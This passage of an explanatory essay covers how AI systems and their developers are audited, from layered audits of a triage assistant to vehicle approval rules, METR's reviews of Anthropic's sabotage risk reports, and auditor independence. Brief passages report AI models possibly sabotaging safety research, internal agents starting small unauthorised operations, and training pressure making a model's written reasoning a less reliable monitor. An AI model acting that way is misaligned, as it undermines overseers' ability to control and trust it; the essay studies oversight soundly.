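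Once hospitals are using the assistant, its logs show that it also underrates patients who mix Portuguese and English. The triage firm sends these cases to the developer, which can use them to retrain the model and correct the model card, giving the next application auditor a better criterion.

The governance auditor checks that the developer uses such reports. For example, the auditor can pick 40 reports from customers and trace each to a decision, much as an IT auditor traces software changes to approvals. If the developer can show a decision for only 25 of them, its procedure for learning from customers isn't working, even if the written policy is excellent. The governance auditor also checks that the developer has stated which uses it allows, because the application auditor will compare the product with that list.

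Different organisations can do the three audits. Mökander and colleagues expect governance auditors to understand how companies work, model auditors to be highly technical, and application auditors to know the relevant field, such as medicine. They suggest that existing regulators could take on some of the work, for instance by adding application audits to the approval of medical devices.

### Three good results and an update nobody tested

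Suppose an auditor finds proper approval for all 60 software changes sampled at the triage firm, testers find no missed emergencies among 300, and a notified body certifies the assistant. These results support each other. The test applies only to the version the testers used, and the approval records are evidence that nobody has since changed that version without a check. The notified body relies on both the test and the records. But the records cover only the firm's own changes.

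Suppose the developer replaces the language model with a better one under the same name. When a description was vague, the old model's reply included a guess at the urgency level, whereas the new model's reply is, sensibly, a question. The firm's software finds no urgency level in that reply and puts the patient in the ordinary queue, so a man who types "chest feels odd" while having a heart attack waits two hours.

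A governance auditor would find that the developer's staff had tested and approved the new model. A model auditor would find it more accurate than the old one. The application auditor examined the assistant while it still used the old model and found that it worked. All three could be right, because the fault appears only when the new model runs with the firm's software, and nobody has tested the two together.

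Auditors could close this gap by coordinating their work. The governance auditor would check that the developer announces new versions and keeps the old one available while customers test the replacement. The application auditor would check that the firm repeats its tests before switching and monitors how many replies lack an urgency level. If such replies rise from one in 1,000 to one in 20, a hospital with 200 patients a day will go from about one every five days to ten a day. An alert set at three a day would probably go off on the first day.

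It also matters whether anyone at the triage firm reads the developer's announcements. Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits for companies that build on language models but thought them too difficult because so many different companies do so. The triage firm would get one anyway, since a notified body audits the quality management systems of medical-device makers. But a firm that sells a homework helper might never have an outsider examine its procedures.

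### Approval of automated vehicles

Regulators of automated vehicles already combine an audit of the maker with tests of the product and monitoring in use. The EU's 2022 approval rules require a safety management system, criteria for judging the results of virtual tests, and reports on vehicles in use. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, and they are still in force.

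On 24 June 2026 a UN forum of vehicle regulators voted for worldwide rules of the same kind, with support from China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, among others. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules cover systems that take over all the driving in at least some situations, including those that can ask a person to take back control. Lane-keeping aids and similar driver assistance fall under other rules. The maker must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

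Auditors examine the maker's safety management system, which must cover development, production and the vehicle's use on the road. They might ask how engineers look for new hazards and who can stop a software release.

The maker tests the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. In simulation, engineers can repeat a near-collision thousands of times with small variations, which would be too dangerous on a road. But simulated tyres may grip a wet surface better than real ones, so the maker has to show that its simulations are credible, for example by repeating some braking tests on a track and comparing the stopping distances. On public roads, the system meets situations that nobody thought to simulate.

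The maker then presents the evidence in a safety case, a document in which it also states its safety claims and argues that the evidence supports them. For instance, a maker might claim that its car will stop for a child who runs out from behind a parked van. The evidence could be simulations and track tests with a dummy, and the maker would have to argue that these covered enough speeds, distances and lighting conditions.

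Each vehicle must carry a data recorder, and after approval the maker must monitor its vehicles and report serious incidents. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes this reporting as a feedback loop for regulators.

Deaths and serious crashes are too rare to give early warning, so regulators are also looking for measures of near misses. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists research that the European Commission presented in October 2026. The research used driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measures could tell crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead worked best, scoring 0.883. This means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time, compared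 with 50 per cent by chance. But the data came from human drivers, and automated cars may show different warning signs before they crash.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. This makes it harder for a maker to tune a car to a known test, as Volkswagen did with emissions. It also leaves more to the approving authority's judgement, so a weak authority could accept a poor argument.

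The main parts of the UN rules do not include a separate audit of the AI model. This may matter more as makers adopt end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. In October 2026 Japan asked the other regulators to consider whether such systems need their own requirements, because it is hard to tell why these systems make a decision or what caused an accident.

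### What the UN forum adopted in 2026

The forum voted for two instruments because countries approve vehicles in different ways. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that members are expected to start bringing such a regulation into national law but can decline if they give written reasons, so the vote didn't change American law.

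The other instrument, provisionally numbered 185, is for members of a 1958 agreement, who recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It isn't in force yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) formally notified members of the draft only on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted, and take effect, unless more than a fifth of them object. No manufacturer can therefore get approval under it before the end of January 2027, and there is no record yet of how well it works.

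Regulators are already preparing changes. At a meeting in Sydney in October, the European Commission proposed explicitly linking monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the vehicle's approval, which suggests that the current text leaves this link too vague. British officials listed requirements that lack instructions for assessing them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

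### Objections to the scheme

Models need auditing as well as applications, because some risks depend largely on the model, such as whether an attacker can extract someone's social security number from it. If 1,000 firms build on a model, one thorough audit of it is better than 1,000 separate attempts by firms that can't see the training data. Whether an answer discriminates depends on where someone uses it, as Mökander and colleagues concede, because what counts as unjust varies between countries and uses. The conflicting results from tests of models that rank job applicants support them.

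Nobody has a fully valid measure of "truthfulness" or "robustness". TruthfulQA, one of the tests that Mökander and colleagues recommend, has 817 questions across 38 subjects, or about 21 per subject. Even if a subject's 21 questions were a random sample and a model answered them all correctly, its true error rate in that subject could be as high as 13 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Mökander and colleagues concede that a high score doesn't establish that a model will be truthful in a specialised field, and that it may be impossible to solve every such problem.

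They reply that courts settle disputes about truth every day without an agreed philosophical definition of it, and that some measures are still better than others. This justifies using imperfect tests, but not calling a model truthful because it passes one. The auditor should report which questions the model answered and how many it got right.

Vehicle regulators have a similar difficulty with the "competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed wording that treats this driver as a general concept. Each maker would explain how it applies the concept, with no method preferred over others. The authority could then examine each maker's reasoning, but two makers may compare their cars with quite different drivers.

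Collaboration could also weaken an auditor's independence. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to help developers reduce risks and shape future models, as well as check the developers' claims. They reason that developers have knowledge and resources that auditors need. In a separate review, Mökander notes that safety auditors often struggle to get evidence because they depend on the cooperation of the companies they examine. But testers who advise their clients can get too close to them, as the Grenfell Tower inquiry found. Certifiers of AI management systems are not allowed to recommend specific solutions.

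The paper concedes that people can reasonably doubt how independent a collaborative auditor is, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between collaboration and independence. A developer can give an auditor documents, computing power and explanations without asking for advice on the design. If it wants advice, it can hire someone other than the auditor, so that next year's auditor isn't judging their own suggestions.

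Mökander and colleagues concede that the scheme's governance audits make less sense if many organisations can train and distribute language models. Anyone can already download an open-weight model, retrain it and publish the new version, which leaves no obvious time for an audit and perhaps no organisation to examine.

Even with a few large developers, it may be unclear who is responsible for the whole system. If the triage assistant fails, the developer can point to a limitation in its model card, the triage firm can point to its certificate, and each auditor can say that the fault was outside the audit's scope. Mökander and colleagues concede that they don't specify who should do the audits and that, when they wrote, no institutions existed to carry out the scheme. They suggest that developers could require application audits as a condition of using their models. A developer that was alone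 in requiring them might lose customers to a less demanding competitor.

One manufacturer normally has to defend the whole safety case for an automated vehicle. British officials are considering whether authorities could instead approve a supplier's driving system separately from the cars it is used in, as they already do with tyres and lights. A single audit of the supplier could then serve many types of car. But in their October 2026 paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the officials warned that the requirements would be hard to divide, that companies might withhold information from each other, and that it could be unclear who was legally responsible.

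## Audits of the companies building the most capable models

Auditing only the triage assistant reveals little about the company that trained its language model. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They count a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

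The auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims and judge the developer against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would need information that developers don't publish, and sometimes shouldn't, because a full description of a safeguard can help someone get round it. An auditor can read the description in confidence and publish only a conclusion, as financial auditors do with a company's contracts and bank records.

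Several people who wrote the paper work for organisations that assess AI developers or their models, such as METR, Transluce and Apollo Research. Their employers would benefit if more developers needed audits.

### Why auditors should examine the whole company

Suppose a developer's engineers spend six months using a new model to write code and run experiments before the public hears of it. Customers can't test the model and certifiers don't examine it, because it isn't for sale. It could still damage the developer's systems or be stolen. An auditor who tested only the developer's public chatbot would miss both dangers.

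Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a wrong conclusion about a company from an accurate check of one part of it. An auditor can make this error by testing a model with strict filters when customers use a version with looser ones. Parts that are safe separately may also fail together, as when the triage firm's software couldn't handle the new model's replies. A developer may protect the service it sells much better than the computers that store the model's parameters, and anyone who stole the parameters could run the model without the developer's filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

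Auditors would examine the developer's models and software, its governance and its computing hardware. Hardware records can reveal a model that the developer didn't disclose. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 9 million chip-days of computing over 90 days, but its logs account for only 8.1 million. The missing 900,000 chip-days equal 10,000 chips running for the whole period. Repairs and idle time might explain the gap, but so might an undisclosed training run, so the auditor has to ask the developer about it.

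The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI, information security, and harm from people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Wider effects on society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, are hard to trace to one company's actions, and Brundage and colleagues leave them out.

Much of the work on governance is IT auditing. Auditors would read release checklists and records of decisions, then interview staff to find out whether they follow the written process. The technical work comes from model testing. Auditors would run their own evaluations, try to get past the safeguards, and repeat some of the developer's tests to see whether they get the same results. They would also check that the model they tested is the one customers use, much as a certifier compares a tested kettle with kettles from a shop. The plans to accredit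 auditors and keep checking after the first report also resemble product certification. Auditors would report a conclusion, but they couldn't keep a model off the market, so a government, customer or insurer would have to act on the report.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor checked.

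| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can detect | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the developer states | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | That the areas sampled are typical and the developer isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Careless safety work; selective use of test results; staff not following policy | Early to mid-2026 |
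| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

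Suppose a developer states that it tested a model for dangerous hacking skills and approved the release only after the model's safeguards worked. At AAL-1, the auditor runs similar tests through an interface, with the safety filters on and off, and reads the developer's account of its decision. The auditor can tell whether the model has obvious hacking skills but mostly has to trust the account.

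At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, reads the records of the release decision and interviews people in several departments. If managers approved the release before the results arrived, the auditor has a good chance of finding out. A developer that kept false records and coached its staff could still pass.

An AAL-3 auditor watches major training runs and release decisions as they happen and can examine any system or process. AAL-4 is the only level at which the auditor assumes that the developer may use every opportunity to cheat. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections and check the hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 with verifying an arms-control treaty, and suggest that the United States and China might need it if they agreed on safety standards for AI.

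The level describes the auditor's confidence rather than the developer's safety, so an AAL-3 auditor could report with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the most advanced. Their very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and possibly several million dollars a year for the upper levels. Neither recommended level is designed to catch a developer that lies skilfully, which is a serious limitation when the developer has a lot to gain from releasing a model early.

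### Practice at the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than ordinary customers. Evaluators usually tested a model once and paid little attention to how the developer made decisions. They worked under confidential contracts, and developers' published reports often omitted the methods and sometimes the evaluators' names. The evaluations were voluntary, and only a few developers took part.

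Even so, British and American government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release. A few evaluators had started to examine developers' written arguments about risk as well as their models. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count METR's review of a report by Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions, such as secretly undermining safety research. The report didn't cover people misusing a model, for instance to make weapons.

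METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out on the same day, 28 October. It covered only sabotage risk, mainly for the model Claude Opus 4. METR used Anthropic's own claim as the criterion, checking whether the evidence was clear and reasonably complete, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. No outside standard specified how low the risk had to be.

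METR had about ten weeks. Anthropic gave it the full text of the report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, samples of test data, and answers to questions. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that the company knew of no special reason its test results would be misleading.

One answer on this checklist turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic first stated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. METR asked for details rather than simply filing the checklist, and Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

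METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. If one in five of the relevant employees would have known that an answer was wrong, interviewing one at random would have a 20 per cent chance of reaching such a person, and interviewing ten would have about an 89 per cent chance. Volunteers aren't a random sample, so interviewing ten of them might provide less assurance than this.

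METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR still thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would reveal a model with bad intentions, but it was not very worried because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much harm. The same gaps in the evidence would be more serious for a more capable model.

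METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing went into its models, and it could not publish the checklist answers. Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication but changed nothing. METR didn't examine the company's governance or security as a whole. Readers can reasonably conclude that competent outsiders found Anthropic's argument about one model convincing, but not that the company is safe.

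### What changed in 2026

METR's later reviews show what an auditor can find by going back to the original data. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raised the possibility that the follow-up had pressured these employees. Even if all 16 had said no from the start and were a random sample, up to 17 per cent of staff could have thought such a replacement possible, at 95 per cent confidence.

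In May, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it judged the report's evidence inadequate and based this conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests. Outsiders who saw only the shared conclusion would not know how weak Anthropic's own case was.

METR also began to examine models that developers use internally. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies without waiting for each public release, and judged that AI agents inside them could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but not ones that would be very hard to stop.

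One important improvement in the terms was that none of the four companies had the right to approve the industry report, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's March review of Opus 4.6. However, until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could leave the project without METR telling the public. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and said that its need for good relations with the companies had affected such decisions.

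In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started getting access similar to an employee's. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which few evaluators could provide.

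The public did not see more of the evidence when auditors gained more access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to report the redactions and publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see.

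METR was free to disagree with Anthropic, and did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Two weeks earlier, METR had published a much lighter review of a different section of the same Anthropic report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR disclosed these limits. Someone who knew only that METR had reviewed Anthropic's report could not tell how much the two reviews differed.

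### What laws and agreements require

Only one of the three US state laws on frontier developers requires an independent audit.

| Rule | Who it covers | Outside examination | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models | None required | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | None required | In force from January 2027 |
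| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent audit every year | In force from January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that have signed its safety chapter and provide models with "systemic risk" | Tests of the model by independent evaluators, with exceptions | Published in July 2025 |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | An external auditor | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |

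Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must explain in the framework how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to hire any. The developer must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send the state summaries of its risk assessments for models used internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. New York has similar rules but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident.

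The developer writes its own framework, so it largely chooses the criterion that a regulator or auditor will use. An auditor can check a promise to test each model for dangerous hacking skills and delay release if it completes more than a fifth of the developer's tasks, but a vague promise to "take appropriate precautions" is much easier to keep. Illinois modelled its law on California's, so its auditors could face the same problem unless the state or the profession develops more specific requirements.

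The laws also leave some risks out. Brundage and colleagues judge that the California and New York laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and don't cover harms such as emotional dependence, while the EU code fully covers the first three and partly covers the last.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply either way. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, though these tests are not audits of the company. Companies can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days, finds no qualified evaluators.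 In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the six companies agreed to in December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

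### Whether audits can start before shared standards exist

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, thinks the accord has a serious gap because it doesn't define who may assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise to hire an auditor by having a small firm test a single chatbot for three weeks, or by letting a large team interview staff and inspect internal models for six months. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, defined criteria, and reports that clearly state what the assessors left out. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Her description of the gap is still fair, and METR's two very different reviews of the same Anthropic report support it.

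Some of an auditor's work doesn't depend on shared standards, though. Nobody needed an industry standard to see that a missing answer isn't a "no", or that a statement about training needed correcting. When a company makes a specific claim, the auditor can use that claim as the criterion. Early audits can therefore catch errors and unsupported conclusions, and give companies a reason to check their own work.

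Without shared standards, it is much harder to compare companies or decide whether a risk is acceptable. Auditors might confirm that one developer delays release if a model completes 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and that another does so at 60 per cent on easier tasks, but a government still couldn't tell which company is more careful. The phrase "very low but not negligible" has no agreed meaning either. It could mean a chance of one in 10,000 or one in a million, and that difference matters enormously if the harm is a catastrophe.

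One argument for starting now is that good standards need evidence, much of which only the companies have. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, says this leaves governments with a dilemma, because acting too early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, but concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. One of its authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

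Brundage and colleagues add that other industries often waited for a disaster before acting. The United States required approval of new medicines before sale only after a poisonous drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. Auditors also have to learn by doing. METR's checklist, its interviews and its practice of reporting important redactions came from real reviews, and a standards committee could now adopt or improve them.

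Companies may come to treat weak early terms as normal. A developer that has always had a veto over its auditor's report won't readily give it up, and a customer may not know that the veto exists. The first auditors hired under the accord could reduce this risk by stating in every report what they examined, what they took on trust, and whether the company could block or redact their findings. They could do this in January 2027, long before anyone agrees on how safe a frontier model has to be.

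## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own external auditor, as companies do in most audits. The auditor has to tell outsiders the truth about the company, but the company decides whether to rehire it the next year. An auditor can keep the client without lying, by asking for fewer records, accepting a weak explanation or calling a serious fault minor, and outsiders would struggle to notice. If customers can't tell a strict auditor's report from a lenient one's, the lenient auditor also has the advantage in winning new clients.

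### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron used partnerships run by its own finance chief to hide debts and inflate profits. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits for earlier years by nearly $600 million, and a month later it filed for bankruptcy. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts every year.

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. A partner who refused to approve the accounts would have put all $52 million at risk. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They worried about its accounting but noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Soon afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen expert who had objected to some of its accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron work.

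Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as regulators began to investigate, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* reports that the firm gave up its American licences and that rivals bought most of its practices. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. It also made them change the lead partner every five years and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. ISO/IEC 42006 similarly bars those who certify AI management systems from advising the organizations they certify. Neither set of rules stops auditors from depending on the fees that audited companies pay them.

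### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when companies can no longer choose their auditor or set the auditor's fee.

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year. An audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify it for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

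The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
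- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of those plants, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

At plants that chose their own auditor, the auditors reported that 93 per cent of readings for particulates (soot and dust) were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 41 per cent were. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, low enough for a plant to appear legal but not so low as to raise suspicion.

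| | Plants that chose their auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: share of readings that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent but didn't end them. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new terms. This is strong evidence that the terms changed what auditors reported, and that the new system had not simply attracted more honest firms.

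About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the fall at 28 per cent. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

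This pattern probably arose because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They doubt higher fees alone would have done much, because without checks an auditor could pocket the extra money.

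Gujarat's regulator approved the first three changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. Software now assigns the auditors at random. Plants pay for their audits again, but at a fixed price, so they can't reward a lenient auditor with more money or more work.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers could also pay fixed fees into a fund and have a third party assign the auditors. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and far fewer teams can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. If only four teams are good enough and two have recently advised the developer, only two remain for random assignment. A new team also needs months to learn a developer's systems. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. The developer should then be unable to dismiss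 them early.

The shortage of clients is just as much of a problem. Other professions often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal amounts would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit, or auditors with other kinds of clients. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. Many experts have recently worked for a developer, but they could still help with a narrow technical task under someone else's direction.

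A correct result is also harder to define for an AI model than for a chimney's emissions. Engineers who sample the same chimney by the same method should get similar numbers, but two honest teams testing a model's hacking skills may get very different results because one gave the model better tools. Paying auditors a bonus for matching a second team's results would encourage them to run the most conventional tests and avoid unusual ones that might find more.

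Other parts of an audit have clear answers, such as whether managers approved a release before the test results arrived. A second team can recheck these parts, as the colleges rechecked pollution readings. It should recheck something in every audit, because there are so few audits. With a 20 per cent chance of a check on each reading, a Gujarat auditor who invented ten readings had an 89 per cent chance of being checked at least once. If the second team rechecked only one AI audit in five, an auditor who did two dishonest audits a year would have a 36 per cent chance of being checked that year.

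Honest reports also need to be backed by penalties. The Gujarat regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, whereas an AI developer that gets a bad report may face only embarrassment.

### Five kinds of auditor

Governments and companies have at least five arrangements to choose from, all of which exist in other fields or already in AI.

| Who audits | Example | Independence | Skill | Speed | Access |
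|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms | Accounting firms | Weak if the auditee chooses them | Can pay for experts | Fast | Whatever the contract allows |
| A government agency | US Food and Drug Administration | Strong towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Hard to build on public salaries | Often slow | Best, since a law can compel it |
| An industry body | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Weak, since members fund it | Members can lend experts | Fairly fast | Good if members trust it with secrets |
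| A non-profit | METR | Good if donors pay | High but scarce | Fast | Usually voluntary |
| An international organisation | International Atomic Energy Agency | Strong towards any one company or country | Can recruit worldwide | Slow | Needs governments' consent |

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sends engineers to inspect each other's plants. Operators want these inspections to be strict because an accident at one plant could shut down all of them. AI developers also share an interest in avoiding a disaster, but they compete much more directly than nuclear operators do and would hesitate to show their research to a rival's engineers.

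A non-profit that takes no fees still needs the developer to give it access, and METR has admitted that this affected some of what it published. A government agency with legal powers to demand access doesn't have this problem. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a public body can recruit skilled testers, though it has relied on developers' cooperation. International inspectors would be most useful if countries agreed to limit dangerous AI and each wanted proof that the others were complying.

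A combination would probably work better than any one of the five. A public agency could assign the auditors, set the fees and demand access, while private firms and non-profits did the testing. Gujarat divides the work in much the same way. The agency would need some protection from its own government, which may want a favourable report on a model that its armed forces use.

### Supervising the auditors

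Before Sarbanes-Oxley, American accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. The Act gave the job to the PCAOB, a non-profit body that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. Listed companies and brokers must fund it, so they can't withhold the money when they dislike its findings. The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and some at random, then check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.

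Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits in which the auditor did not:

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

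These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary audits, because inspectors look for risky ones. Accounts can also be correct even if the auditor did too little to confirm them, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte.

For the four largest firms together, the rate fell from 20 to 8 per cent in a year. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, suspects that the regulator has become more lenient, though he admits that this explanation is speculative. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, and audit firms can challenge draft findings privately before publication.

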